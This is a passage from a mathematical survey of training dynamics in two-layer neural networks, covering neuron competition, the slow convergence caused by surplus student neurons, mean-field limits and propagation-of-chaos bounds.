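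$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\big[A(1-p-q)+\kappa(1-p)\big],\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q\,A(1-p-q),$$

with $A=4c_0^2r$ and $\kappa=4c_2^2$. Zhou and colleagues compare this form to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete for the same resources.

Under independent growth, the errors in the brackets would keep their initial values. The mass inside the subspace would then grow at rate $A+\kappa$ and the mass outside at rate $A$, so both would grow forever. In the real network, $A$ is much larger than $\kappa$, which holds $p+q$ close to 1. Setting the derivative of $p+q$ to zero gives $A(1-p-q)\approx-\kappa p(1-p)$, and therefore

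$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx\kappa\,p(1-p)^2,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}\approx-\kappa\,p\,q^2 .$$

As the mass inside the subspace grows, the total slightly exceeds what the mean requires, and this small excess shrinks the mass outside. The two groups therefore compete, even though the gradient contains no explicit competition term.

The favored group's advantage, $\kappa(1-p)$, also disappears as $p$ approaches 1. Without weight decay, the mass outside the subspace eventually falls only like $1/(\kappa t)$. Weight decay keeps $p$ slightly below 1, which preserves part of the advantage and makes the final decline exponential. The table shows the solution for $|z|$ features when 1% of the mass starts inside the subspace. In the last column, the weight decay is strong enough to stop $p$ at 0.95.

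| Outside mass $q$ remaining | Time without weight decay | Time with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 790 | 67 |

### From the subspace to individual directions

After the subspace step, most neurons still point in mixed directions within the subspace. The parts of the target of degree 4 and above distinguish the features. For a neuron with an unusually large squared overlap $s$ with one feature, the leading equation is

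$$\frac{ds}{dt}\approx2(1-s)\big(4c_4^2s^2+6c_6^2s^3+\cdots\big).$$

The right-hand side contains only the neuron's own overlap, so the equation again takes the isolated form at this stage. The neurons with the largest overlaps align first, while the rest hardly turn. Unlike at small initialization, the output is large. The isolated form holds because the output has already fitted the lower-degree parts, and the proof has to show that these fits stay accurate enough not to disturb the weaker signal.

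The newly aligned neurons hold little mass at first, but they gain more from the unaligned ones in a second competition. This competition follows the same kind of two-group equation, and the aligned neurons' advantage comes from the coefficients of degree 4 and above. For $|z|$, this advantage is about a seventh as strong as the one that moved mass into the subspace. Because the network divides its output by $m$, a neuron that fits a feature alone must reach a squared length of about $m$.

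Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss falls in three steps. The table gives the time of each, up to logarithmic factors, and how much each part of a target with 20 absolute-value features contributes to the loss at zero output:

| What the network learns | Transition time | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (degree 0) | $1/r$ | 127.3 |
| Subspace (degree 2) | 1 | 3.2 |
| Individual directions (degree 4 and above) | $r$ | 0.45 |

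The network removes over 99% of this loss before it identifies a single feature. For such a target, a low loss relative to its starting value is therefore poor evidence that the neurons have specialized, and one has to measure their alignment directly.

### The theorem and the simulation

The theorem covers orthonormal features of equal strength. It requires a width that is polynomial in $d$ and at least $d^3$, and about $d^{3+c}$ samples for a small constant $c>0$. Under these conditions, training reaches a small population loss with probability at least $1-1/r$. Zhou and colleagues describe these requirements as sufficient for their proof and do not expect them to be sharp.

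The number of features must also satisfy

$$\log^2d<\frac{r}{\log^2r}<r\log^2r<\log^3d .$$

With natural logarithms, no whole numbers $r$ and $d$ satisfy this condition until $d$ has more than 700,000 digits. The theorem therefore describes the training mechanism in an extreme limit, and only simulations can show whether it operates at practical sizes.

The algorithm also differs slightly from ordinary gradient flow. For a short interval after the first neurons align, neurons above a certain length move $m$ times faster than usual. Zhou and colleagues need this change to control the second competition, and removing it is an open problem. They also switch off weight decay near the end, because it prevents an exact fit.

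The simulation uses ordinary gradient descent with 100-dimensional inputs, 20 features, 250 neurons and 50,000 samples. For this dimension, the theorem would require at least a million neurons and more than a million samples. The loss still fell in the predicted order: the total mass stabilized quickly, then moved into the feature subspace, and finally concentrated on aligned neurons. This result supports the competitive mechanism well outside the theorem's range, but only for one idealized kind of target.

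### A finite network with exact symmetry

The two-group equation assumes that all irrelevant coordinates have the same average mass and that products of different coordinates average to zero. A random network satisfies these assumptions only approximately. Zhou and colleagues therefore first study a symmetrized network, which contains every neuron along with all its mirror images and rearrangements.

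The target does not change if one flips the sign of any coordinate or permutes the irrelevant ones. For each such transformation $\rho$ in the set $\mathcal P$, they apply $\rho$ to the input and average the outputs:

$$\tilde f(x)=\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal P}f(\rho(x)).$$

For example, in two dimensions, a neuron with weights $(0.8,0.6)$ gains copies at $(\pm0.8,\pm0.6)$. The original neuron's coordinates have product 0.48, but the products sum to zero over the four sign combinations. Gradient flow on the population loss preserves this symmetry, so the sum stays zero throughout training. With 20 features in 100 dimensions, each neuron has about $10^{149}$ copies, so the symmetrized network is a proof device, too large to simulate directly.

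The loss of the actual network splits exactly into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f-f_*)^2]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(\tilde f-f_*)^2]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f-\tilde f)^2],$$

where $f_*$ is the target. No cross term remains, because $\tilde f-f_*$ is unchanged by the transformations and $f-\tilde f$ averages to zero over them. The competition equations control the first part. The proof then has to show that the second stays small.

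It does this by pairing each actual neuron with the copy that has the same starting weights. The networks differ for two reasons. First, the paired neurons drift apart because the actual network trains on a finite sample and lacks exact symmetry. Second, one copy per neuron only approximates the average over all copies, with a squared error that shrinks roughly like $1/m$. A Grönwall argument bounds the combined effect, as in the tracking lemma, but here the reference neurons interact.

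Bounding the drift with a single exponential over all of training would require a width larger than any polynomial in $d$, so Zhou and colleagues bound it separately in each stage. The pairing also avoids a problem with comparing the finite network to an infinite-width one, in which some neurons start better aligned than any in the finite network and so move ahead of them.

### Several students for one teacher neuron

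Surplus neurons can slow convergence even when the target has a single feature and all of them align with it. Suppose the teacher is one ReLU neuron, $\varphi(v\cdot x)$ with $\|v\|=1$, and the student is $\sum_{j=1}^n\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$. One student neuron is enough to match the teacher, and the loss then falls exponentially. With two or more, it falls only like $t^{-3}$. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) prove convergence at this rate for gradient descent from small random weights, and a matching lower bound for gradient flow.

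The early part of training fits the isolated-neuron picture well. While all the students are short, student $i$ at angle $\theta_i$ to the teacher follows

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}\approx\frac1{2\pi}\big[(\pi-\theta_i)\,v+\sin\theta_i\;\omega_i\big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on that student's direction, so each student turns toward the teacher almost independently. The other students disturb it only in proportion to their total length.

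Under this isolated equation, the angle becomes small, but the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the teacher remains. If a student starts at right angles to the teacher, its perpendicular part approximately doubles during alignment, and the angle falls because the parallel part grows much more.

Next, the students together fit the teacher's length. Since they point in nearly the same direction, they are active on nearly the same inputs and all move with velocity about $\tfrac12(v-\sum_jw_j)$. The gap between their sum and $v$ therefore shrinks exponentially at rate $n/2$, which is faster with more students. Isolated neurons would keep growing after their sum reached $v$. After this step, the remaining error comes mainly from differences between the students.

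### Why the differences decay slowly

Suppose two students of equal length are tilted by a small angle $\theta$ on opposite sides of the teacher, with $w_1+w_2=v$. On inputs that activate both, the output is $w_1\cdot x+w_2\cdot x=v\cdot x$, which equals the label. On inputs that activate neither, the output and the label are both zero. The opposite tilts therefore cancel except on inputs that activate exactly one student.

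Only a fraction $2\theta/\pi$ of the inputs lie in this region, and the error there is of order $\theta$. The squared error is of order $\theta^2$ on a share of order $\theta$, so the loss is of order $\theta^3$. The closed formula for ReLU correlations gives

$$L\approx\frac{\theta^3}{6\pi}.$$

At $\theta=0.1$, about 6% of the inputs activate only one student, and the loss is $5\times10^{-5}$. Such a small loss gives the gradient little slope with which to remove the tilt. Under gradient flow,

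$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}\approx-\frac{\theta^2}{\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta(t)\approx\frac{\theta_0}{1+\theta_0t/\pi}.$$

For large $t$, the angle is about $\pi/t$ and the loss is about $1.6/t^3$. When the angle halves, its rate of decrease falls to a quarter, whereas under exponential decay the rate would fall to half.

With more students, Xu and Du measure the sum of the distances between the students' perpendicular parts. They prove that this sum cannot fall faster than order $1/t$, and that the loss is at least on the order of the sum's cube. The sum is zero for a single student. It is also zero if all students start identical or exactly parallel to the teacher, and the loss then falls exponentially even with surplus neurons. Random initialization produces these starts with probability zero. If the perpendicular parts point in similar directions, gradient flow separates them further,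 so the interaction between students does not return the network to exponential convergence.

With every constant set to 1, the two rates compare as follows:

| Target loss | Time at rate $e^{-t}$ | Time at rate $t^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 6.9 | 10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 100 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 10,000 |

At moderate accuracy, the difference is small and can even favor the surplus network at first. Suppose two mirror-image students start at right angles to the teacher with length 0.001. When their sum fits the teacher, their angle is about 0.004, giving a loss of about $3\times10^{-9}$. They reach this loss at about $t=9$, compared with $t=18$ for one student, because two students fit the teacher's length twice as fast. The loss then stays almost flat for hundreds of units of time and takes about 11,000 units to reach $10^{-12}$. Smaller starting weights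 leave a smaller angle, so the slow decay still occurs but begins at a lower loss.

Xu and Du's guarantee requires the starting weights to have a standard deviation of at most $n^{-4226}/\sqrt d$, up to a constant. For two students, the first factor alone is about $10^{-1272}$. Xu and Du's simulations used a standard deviation of 0.1 and still showed the slowdown for every $n\ge2$ they tried, with the measured exponent approaching −3. The slow decay therefore does not depend on the proof's extremely small initialization.

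### How far the slow rate extends

If the gradient's length is at least of order $L^{2/3}$, gradient flow reduces the loss $L$ at least as fast as $t^{-3}$, up to a constant. The loss then satisfies $dL/dt\le-CL^{4/3}$ for some constant $C>0$, so $L^{-1/3}$ grows at least linearly in time. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* had proved only that the gradient's length is at least of order $L$, which guarantees a rate of $1/t$. Zhou and colleagues use that earlier result for the end of training with absolute-value features, where they bound the time to reach loss $\epsilon$ by order $r/\epsilon$.

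Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient descent balances features*, extend the $t^{-3}$ upper bound to several teacher neurons, with a fixed number of teachers and students. Their analysis begins with students already partly aligned with the teachers. Gradient descent then sorts the students into groups and balances them within each group. An upper bound doesn't rule out faster convergence, so this result alone doesn't show that every such network slows down.

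With a linear teacher, the loss is also nearly flat in some directions around exact fits. Tsikouras and colleagues train both layers and show that with three or more neurons, tilting neurons away from the teacher direction by opposite angles $\theta$ can raise the loss by only order $\theta^3$. They caution that this flatness does not determine how fast stochastic gradient descent converges along the path it actually takes.

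Their main theorem shows that treating neurons as independent can correctly predict more than their final directions. When training starts from small weights, every neuron keeps its early alignment with the teacher direction or its opposite until the network fits the target. Neurons near the same direction stabilize one another as they grow. Neurons near opposite directions are active on almost disjoint sets of inputs, so they hardly interact.

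The early motion also determines how much each neuron finally contributes. Let $s_j$ be the sign of neuron $j$'s output weight and $\theta_\star$ the teacher direction. Among neurons with the same sign, the final contributions are approximately proportional to $G_j^2$, where

$$G_j=\tfrac12\big(|a_j(0)|+s_j\,\theta_\star\cdot w_j(0)\big).$$

If two neurons' input and output weights all start at the same size, and the neurons' alignments with the direction they will reach are 0.5 and −0.5, the first ends up contributing nine times as much as the second. Tsikouras and colleagues tested this in 20 dimensions with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, with 20 runs at each width. The logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 at every width.

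The slow rate for a single ReLU teacher also depends on the size of the training steps. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, describe the nearly flat set of weights as a ravine, with a loss that changes quickly across it and slowly along it. Their method repeatedly takes many short steps to reach the bottom of the ravine, then one long step along it.

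The long step uses Polyak's rule, which sets the step size to the loss minus its minimum, divided by the squared length of the gradient. The minimum is zero here because the student can match the teacher exactly. For the two mirror-image students, this step size is about $\pi/(3\theta)$. Each long step reduces the tilt by a third and the loss by about 70%, however small the tilt already is, so about 23 long steps would reduce the loss by a factor of $10^{12}$.

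Davis and colleagues prove that for two students, the number of gradient evaluations needed near a solution grows only like the square of the logarithm of the required accuracy. In an experiment with two students and 100-dimensional inputs, they took one long step after every 100 short ones. The loss fell nearly exponentially, while constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone both gave the slow decay. *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (2026) uses the same single-neuron problem as a benchmark. The differences between students therefore slow the convergence of gradient flow and fixed-step gradient descent, but a method that lengthens its steps as the slope weakens can remove those differences quickly.

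## Very wide networks: interaction through the average

The isolated-neuron equations fail when the network's output is large and keeps changing while neurons are still learning their features. Each neuron responds to the others only through their average, which depends less on the random starting weights as the network gets wider. For very wide networks, a proof can therefore replace the other neurons with their distribution instead of ignoring them.

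### The mean-field equation

Let $\theta=(a,w)$ stand for all of a neuron's weights and $\psi(x;\theta)=a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$ for its output. The network computes the average $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_j\psi(x;\theta_j)$. The factor $1/m$ also shrinks each neuron's gradient, so the usual convention speeds up time by a factor of $m$ to compensate. Gradient flow on the squared loss then gives

$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=\nabla F(\theta_j)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla K(\theta_j,\theta_i),$$

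$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[y\,\psi(x;\theta)],\qquad K(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}[\psi(x;\theta)\,\psi(x;\theta')],$$

where $\nabla$ differentiates with respect to the moving neuron's weights. The first part is the target term and the second is the interaction term. Each neuron supplies only $1/m$ of the interaction, but there are $m$ of them, so the term does not fade as the network widens.

In the limit, the average over neurons becomes an integral over their distribution $\rho_t$, and a neuron at $\theta$ moves with velocity

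$$v(\theta,\rho_t)=\nabla F(\theta)-\int\nabla K(\theta,\theta')\,\rho_t(d\theta').$$

The distribution must in turn follow from these velocities. For any smooth function $g$, the average of $g$ over the neurons changes at the average rate $\nabla g\cdot v$. Integration by parts turns this into the mean-field equation,

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,v(\theta,\rho_t)\big).$$

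The density at a point changes only because neurons flow in or out.

The dynamics can be solved exactly in a simple case. Suppose every hidden neuron outputs the constant 1, the label is always 1, and only the output weights train, starting as independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Each output weight $a$ then follows $da/dt=1-\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the average output weight. In the infinite-width limit, $\bar a(t)=1-e^{-t}$, so the whole distribution moves right without changing shape, and its total shift approaches 1. Without the interaction term $-\bar a$, each weight would follow $da/dt=1$ and grow without bound.

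Four papers from the spring of 2018 reached this equation by different routes. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived it for single-pass stochastic gradient descent and bounded the error at finite width. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence to it without assuming bounded gradients, but their proof requires a bounded, smooth activation, which rules out the ReLU. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and found nearly the same distribution of output weights with 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated neurons as interacting particles and estimated the random deviations from the limit, using formal asymptotic arguments rather than full proofs. Chizat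 and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied when the limiting flow finds the best possible network.

The limit can make a problem much smaller, because a distribution can have symmetries that no finite set of neurons has. Mei and colleagues' simplest example has two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean and different variances. If the neurons' starting distribution is the same in every direction, it stays that way, and the equation reduces to one for the neurons' lengths. Its numerical solution closely matched the lengths of 800 neurons trained on 40-dimensional inputs.

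### Why neurons should start in every direction

The loss is a convex function of the distribution $\rho$, since $f$ is linear in $\rho$ and the squared loss is convex in $f$. This does not guarantee that training finds the minimum. As Mei and colleagues point out, neurons move continuously and cannot jump, so the flow can make only some of the changes to $\rho$ that would lower the loss.

The correlation of a neuron's output with the residual shows what can go wrong. Define

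$$G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\psi(x;\theta)\big].$$

The velocity of a neuron at $\theta$ is exactly $\nabla G(\theta)$. Adding a small total weight $\delta$ of neurons at $\theta$ changes the loss by

$$-\delta\,G(\theta)+\tfrac12\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(x;\theta)^2],$$

so the loss falls whenever $G(\theta)>0$ and $\delta$ is small enough. Chizat and Bach show that, without a penalty on the weights, a distribution is a global minimum exactly when $G\le0$ everywhere and $G=0$ wherever there are neurons. Convexity makes these conditions sufficient, because a convex loss that cannot fall in any direction is already at its minimum.

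Gradient flow stops under a weaker condition, when $\nabla G=0$ at the neurons' current positions. For a ReLU neuron, doubling all its weights multiplies $G$ by four, so $\nabla G=0$ at a neuron also implies $G=0$ there. But neither condition restricts $G$ in directions that contain no neurons.

The two-ReLU teacher with directions at 90° shows that a missing direction can keep gradient descent from lowering the loss. When every student neuron lies on the bisector, the loss is 0.0885 and no neuron moves. A unit neuron along $v_1$ would have correlation 0.0885 with the residual. Adding a neuron of length $\delta$ in that direction would change the loss by $-0.0885\,\delta+0.25\,\delta^2$, which lowers it to about 0.081 at $\delta=0.18$. The collapsed neurons receive no gradient toward this improvement because none of them points along $v_1$.

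Chizat and Bach's theorem shows that if the distribution of neurons converges, its limit is a global minimum. The theorem assumes that the initial neurons form a closed shell around the origin in weight space, so that every continuous path from a small sphere to a larger one meets the shell. A smooth flow can stretch and bend this shell but cannot tear a hole in it, so there are always neurons in every direction. If the distribution converged to something other than a global minimum, the residual would stabilize and some direction would stay positively correlated with it. Neurons near that direction would then grow exponentially, which contradicts convergence.

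The growth step relies on each neuron being able to scale its own contribution. Without that ability, spreading neurons over all directions is not enough. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons without output weights, using an activation that first falls and then rises. The Gaussian starting weights covered every direction, but training ended at a low loss from one starting scale and at a high loss from another. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes.

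Smoothness also matters, because the ReLU's abrupt switch makes the velocity discontinuous. Chizat and Bach therefore prove their ReLU result for a modified network that replaces each weight $w$ with $w|w|$, so the theorem does not contradict Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, in which ReLU networks of any width stay at a linear fit. In that example, neurons that are inactive on every input never move while their neighbors turn away, which opens the kind of hole that a smooth flow cannot open.

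A finite network cannot form a closed shell, and the earlier count for covering every direction showed that no practical width comes close in high dimension. The theorem also assumes that the flow converges, without giving a rate. The limits of large width and long time can be taken in either order, so some finite network gets as close to the minimum as desired, but the theorem does not give the width required.

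Chizat and Bach acknowledge that a similar guarantee holds for a much cruder method, which places fixed neurons on a fine grid and trains only their output weights, a convex problem. In their experiments, the fixed grid needed exponentially many neurons, while gradient descent needed only slightly more than the target network has. In a two-dimensional example with four teacher neurons, training failed with five ReLU student neurons and succeeded with ten. The full-support condition does not explain this success, since ten neurons leave most directions empty.

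### Comparing each neuron with a mean-field twin

Applying the limit to a finite network requires a bound on the distance between the two. The usual method compares each neuron $\theta_i$ with a copy $\bar\theta_i$ that starts with the same weights but moves with the limiting velocity $v(\bar\theta_i,\rho_t)$. Since $\rho_t$ is deterministic, the copies remain independent draws from it. If the gaps $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta_i$ stay small, the real neurons are also nearly independent, a property called propagation of chaos. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that any fixed number of neurons become jointly independent as the width grows, over any fixed length of training, but they don't give a rate.

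In the toy case, the gap is the same for every neuron. If $\bar a_0$ is the average of the $m$ starting weights, then

$$\Delta_i=-\bar a_0\,(1-e^{-t}),\qquad f_m-f_\infty=\bar a_0\,e^{-t},$$

where $f_m$ and $f_\infty$ are the outputs of the finite and the infinite network. With 10,000 neurons, $\bar a_0$ is typically about 0.01. The gap between each neuron and its twin grows to 0.01 and stays there, while the difference in output falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 by $t=4.6$. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden predict a similar recovery for more general networks. The output deviates from its limit by order $1/\sqrt m$ at any fixed time, and under further conditions by only order $1/m$ once training has lasted much longer than $\log m$.

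### The standard bound grows exponentially

A neuron's velocity differs from its twin's for two reasons. First, the neurons have already moved away from their twins, which changes the velocity by at most $\ell$ times the typical gap if the velocity is Lipschitz. Second, even if every neuron sat exactly on its twin, an average over $m$ random twins would differ from the limiting average by about $C/\sqrt m$. The root-mean-square gap $r(t)$ therefore satisfies

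$$\frac{dr}{dt}\le\ell r+\frac{C}{\sqrt m},\qquad r(0)=0,$$

and Grönwall's inequality gives

$$r(t)^2\le\frac{C^2}{\ell^2m}\big(e^{\ell t}-1\big)^2\le\frac{C^2}{\ell^2}\cdot\frac{e^{Lt}}{m},\qquad L=2\ell .$$

With $L=1$ and the constant in front set to 1, keeping the squared error below 0.01 requires $m\ge100\,e^t$. That is about 15,000 neurons at $t=5$ and 49 billion at $t=20$.

Mei and colleagues prove a bound of order $e^{Ct}/\sqrt m$ on the error before squaring, with a further factor of about the square root of the number of weights per neuron. They do not expect to improve the exponential under their general assumptions, which allow unstable dynamics. The bound is still useful when learning takes a bounded amount of time. In their example with two Gaussian classes, it is enough for the width and the number of training examples to be proportional to the dimension.

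In *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues bound the expected largest squared gap over a training period by a time-dependent constant times $1/m$, plus a term for the noise of stochastic gradient descent. That noise vanishes if each neuron's effective step shrinks as the network widens. If the step stays fixed, the noise remains and the limiting neurons follow random paths. Their continuous model gives every neuron its own independent noise, whereas in actual training all neurons see the same example at each step, so the independence they prove in the fixed-step case may not hold for the real algorithm.

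The standard bound is useless for a hard target because it grows exponentially with training time. For an information exponent of 4 in 100 dimensions, the training time is about 100, ignoring constants, so the exponential factor is $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$.

### Where the error comes from

Glasgow and colleagues replace the single rate $\ell$ with an equation for each gap. To leading order,

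$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt}\approx\underbrace{A_i\,\Delta_i}_{\text{local term}}-\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^mH_{ij}\,\Delta_j}_{\text{interaction term}}+\underbrace{\epsilon_i}_{\text{sampling noise}} .$$

The matrix $A_i$ measures how neuron $i$'s velocity changes when neuron $i$ itself moves, and $H_{ij}$ measures how that velocity changes when neuron $j$ moves. The finite number of neurons contributes noise of order $1/\sqrt m$, and training on $n$ examples adds noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to factors that depend on the dimension.

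The local term amplifies error while a neuron is leaving its starting region. For a target with information exponent $k$, a neuron's alignment follows $d\alpha/dt=\alpha^{k-1}$, so a small gap $\delta$ in its alignment follows $d\delta/dt=(k-1)\alpha^{k-2}\delta$. Comparing the two equations gives

$$\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta(0)}=\Big(\frac{\alpha(t)}{\alpha(0)}\Big)^{k-1}.$$

With $k=4$, the gap grows by a factor of a million as alignment rises from 0.01 to nearly 1. This is large, but it is only a power of the dimension. The standard argument gives a factor of $e^{15{,}000}$, because it applies the largest growth rate, 3, for the entire wait of 5,000 time units. This overestimates the growth because the gap grows quickly only while the neuron is moving quickly, and the neuron cannot do that for long before it is nearly aligned.

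On its own, the interaction term would never increase the mean-square gap, because the matrix $H$ is positive semidefinite. In the toy case, the interaction makes the output recover.

However, interaction combined with the local term can pass errors between neurons that align at different times. Suppose one neuron aligns early and its error grows a millionfold. Interaction transfers part of this error to a neuron that has not yet left its starting region, and that neuron then amplifies it another millionfold. After enough transfers, the error could be exponentially large, even though no single neuron amplified it by more than a power of the dimension.

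Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an error in one neuron has little effect, on average, on the neurons still far from the teacher. Over a training time $T$, this average sensitivity must be at most of order $1/T$. The assumption is plausible in high dimension because neurons that have not yet aligned point in nearly perpendicular directions and interact weakly. Near a teacher neuron, where the students interact strongly, the proof also assumes local strong convexity, meaning that the loss landscape pulls nearby neurons toward the teacher neuron and so shrinks their gaps.

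### Polynomial width for a single direction

The main application in Glasgow and colleagues' paper is a target with one feature direction and information exponent $k\ge4$. The theorem proves that a finite network follows the infinite one until the loss is small if

$$m\ge d^{13k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\ge d^{11k},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension and must itself be large. The required training time is of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$ for a fixed target error. This is shorter than the $d^{k/2}$ in the paper's introduction and matches the escape time of a single isolated neuron.

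The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and any label noise has bounded variance.
- The student's activation equals the function that generates the labels. This function is an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients.
- Every neuron stays on the unit sphere, starts in a uniformly random direction and has the same fixed output weight.

If every constant equals 1, the conditions require $10^{104}$ neurons and $10^{88}$ examples for $k=4$ and $d=100$, far more than the exponential bound requires at this dimension. Under the same assumption, $d^{52}$ is smaller than $e^{d}$ only above about 300 dimensions. The advance is that the required width grows polynomially with the dimension, over a training time that also grows polynomially. The exponents depend on the lowest degree in the target, not the highest. In wide networks whose hidden weights barely move,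 the number of examples must instead grow with the highest degree.

The theorem does not cover exponent 2. In that case, all neurons leave their starting region at about the same time, which violates the averaged condition, and a few start so close to perpendicular that their gaps grow exponentially. The general version of the theorem covers several teacher neurons, but only when a symmetry of the problem maps any teacher neuron to any other. It also excludes mismatched activations. Glasgow and colleagues regard many of these conditions as limitations of the proof, and their simulations at much smaller widths support that view.

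### A bound that holds for all times

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, look at the other end of training, when the loss is already falling. Their argument starts from the fact that the local term depends on the residual. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $A_i$ has size at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$, where $\mathcal L_t$ is the infinite network's mean squared error beyond the label noise. Once the network fits the target, little is left to amplify errors. Over all of training, the local term multiplies a gap by at most

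$$e^{CS},\qquad S=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt .$$

If $\mathcal L_t=(1+t)^{-c}$, then $S=2/(c-2)$. This is 0.5 for $c=6$, 2 for $c=3$ and 20 for $c=2.1$, and it is infinite for $c\le2$.

The gaps can still grow slowly, because sampling noise keeps pushing each neuron in the same direction. For example, in a direction of weight space where the interaction is weak, with strength $\lambda=0.0001$, and the noise is also 0.0001, the gap follows $dz/dt=-0.0001\,z+0.0001$ and eventually approaches 1. A gap of 1 changes the squared output by only $\lambda z^2=0.0001$, because the output barely depends on that direction. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference in output and allow individual neurons to drift. Probabilists call this weaker property weak propagation of chaos.

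The proof follows the gaps up to a time of order $m^{1/6}$, and then uses the fact that gradient flow never increases the loss. From then on, the finite and infinite networks both stay close to the target, so they also stay close to each other. If the infinite network's loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, possibly after an initial delay, the squared difference in output is at most of order

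$$m^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$$

at every time, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension, the delay and the smoothness of the network. Ignoring those factors, a squared error of 0.01 takes 100 neurons when $c\ge6$ and 10,000 when $c=3$. The result also extends to finite training sets and finite step sizes.

Those factors are large. The explicit one contains an exponential term of at least $e^{40}$, which exceeds $10^{17}$ before multiplication by the dimension $d$, and it grows exponentially with the initial delay. A delay of order $\log d$, typical for information exponent 2, multiplies the bound by only a power of $d$, but a delay that is itself a power of $d$, as for higher exponents, makes the bound exponential again. The 2025 result therefore covers a long wait before alignment, while the 2026 result covers slow convergence after a short wait.

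To apply the 2026 theorem, one must show separately that the infinite network's loss falls fast enough. The rate $t^{-3}$ that Xu and Du found for surplus ReLU neurons would be fast enough, but the theorem requires an activation smoother than ReLU.

### Adding noise to training

Another way to keep every direction populated is to add random noise to each step of gradient descent, along with weight decay. Researchers call the infinite-width version mean-field Langevin dynamics. With noise strength $1/\beta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the mean-field equation becomes

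$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,(v(\theta,\rho_t)-\lambda\theta)\big)+\frac1\beta\,\nabla^2\rho_t .$$

The last term makes the neurons diffuse like heat. Mei and colleagues prove that this flow converges to a single distribution from almost any reasonable start, whereas Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes convergence. The limiting density is proportional to $\exp\big(\beta G(\theta)-\tfrac{\beta\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\big)$, which is positive everywhere, so no direction is left without neurons.

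The noise also keeps the neurons from settling exactly where they fit the labels best. With $p$ weights per neuron, it can raise the final loss by an amount of order $p/\beta$, so a low loss requires $\beta$ to be at least proportional to $p$. The noise is then weak, and a neuron takes time of order $e^{\beta h}$ to cross a barrier of height $h$ in its landscape. This fits Mei and colleagues' observation that their proof suggests a training time of order $e^{O(p)}$ in general. Some problems take much less time, but they note that one can construct others that take exponentially long.

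Substituting that training time into the exponential width bound gives a far larger width. For ten weights per neuron and constants equal to 1, the training time is about 22,000, and the width bound exceeds $10^{9{,}500}$.

Later work removed the exponential growth of the width. Glasgow and Bruna review several results that use a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, a condition under which noise brings different distributions together at a guaranteed exponential rate. Under this condition, the finite network stays close to its limit at all times. However, the guaranteed rate can be exponentially small when the noise is weak, so training often needs a very long run time instead of a very large width.

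### Rare neurons that only the infinite network has

All these bounds compare a finite network with its limit, but the limit can learn in ways that no practical network can. Glasgow and colleagues use a scaling argument to describe a case where the target has one feature direction and information exponent $k>2$, and the neurons can grow indefinitely because the activation scales with their length.

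An infinite network contains neurons at every possible starting alignment, including a fraction of about $\exp(-d^{(k-2)/k})$ with an alignment above $d^{-1/k}$. These neurons align in a time of order $d^{(k-2)/k}$. They must then grow exponentially large to make up for their rarity, but because their growth is exponential, this takes only about as long as aligning did. The infinite network therefore learns the target in a time of order $d^{(k-2)/k}$, while a network of polynomial width needs a time of about $d^{(k-2)/2}$.

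The earlier equations for $k=4$ give a rough idea of the difference. In an infinite network in 10,000 dimensions, about one neuron in $7\times10^{22}$ starts with an alignment of at least 0.1. These neurons align at $t\approx50$ and dominate the output by $t\approx155$. In a network with a million neurons, the highest initial alignment is typically 0.049, and that neuron dominates at about $t=240$. The gap widens quickly with dimension. In 100 million dimensions, the infinite network takes about 15,000 units of time and the network with a million neurons takes about 2.1 million.

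Here, a proof that the infinite network learns quickly would be correct but would not apply to any network small enough to train. Widening the network helps only slowly, because the best initial alignment among $m$ neurons grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$. Training unbounded output weights causes the same problem even if the hidden weights have fixed length.

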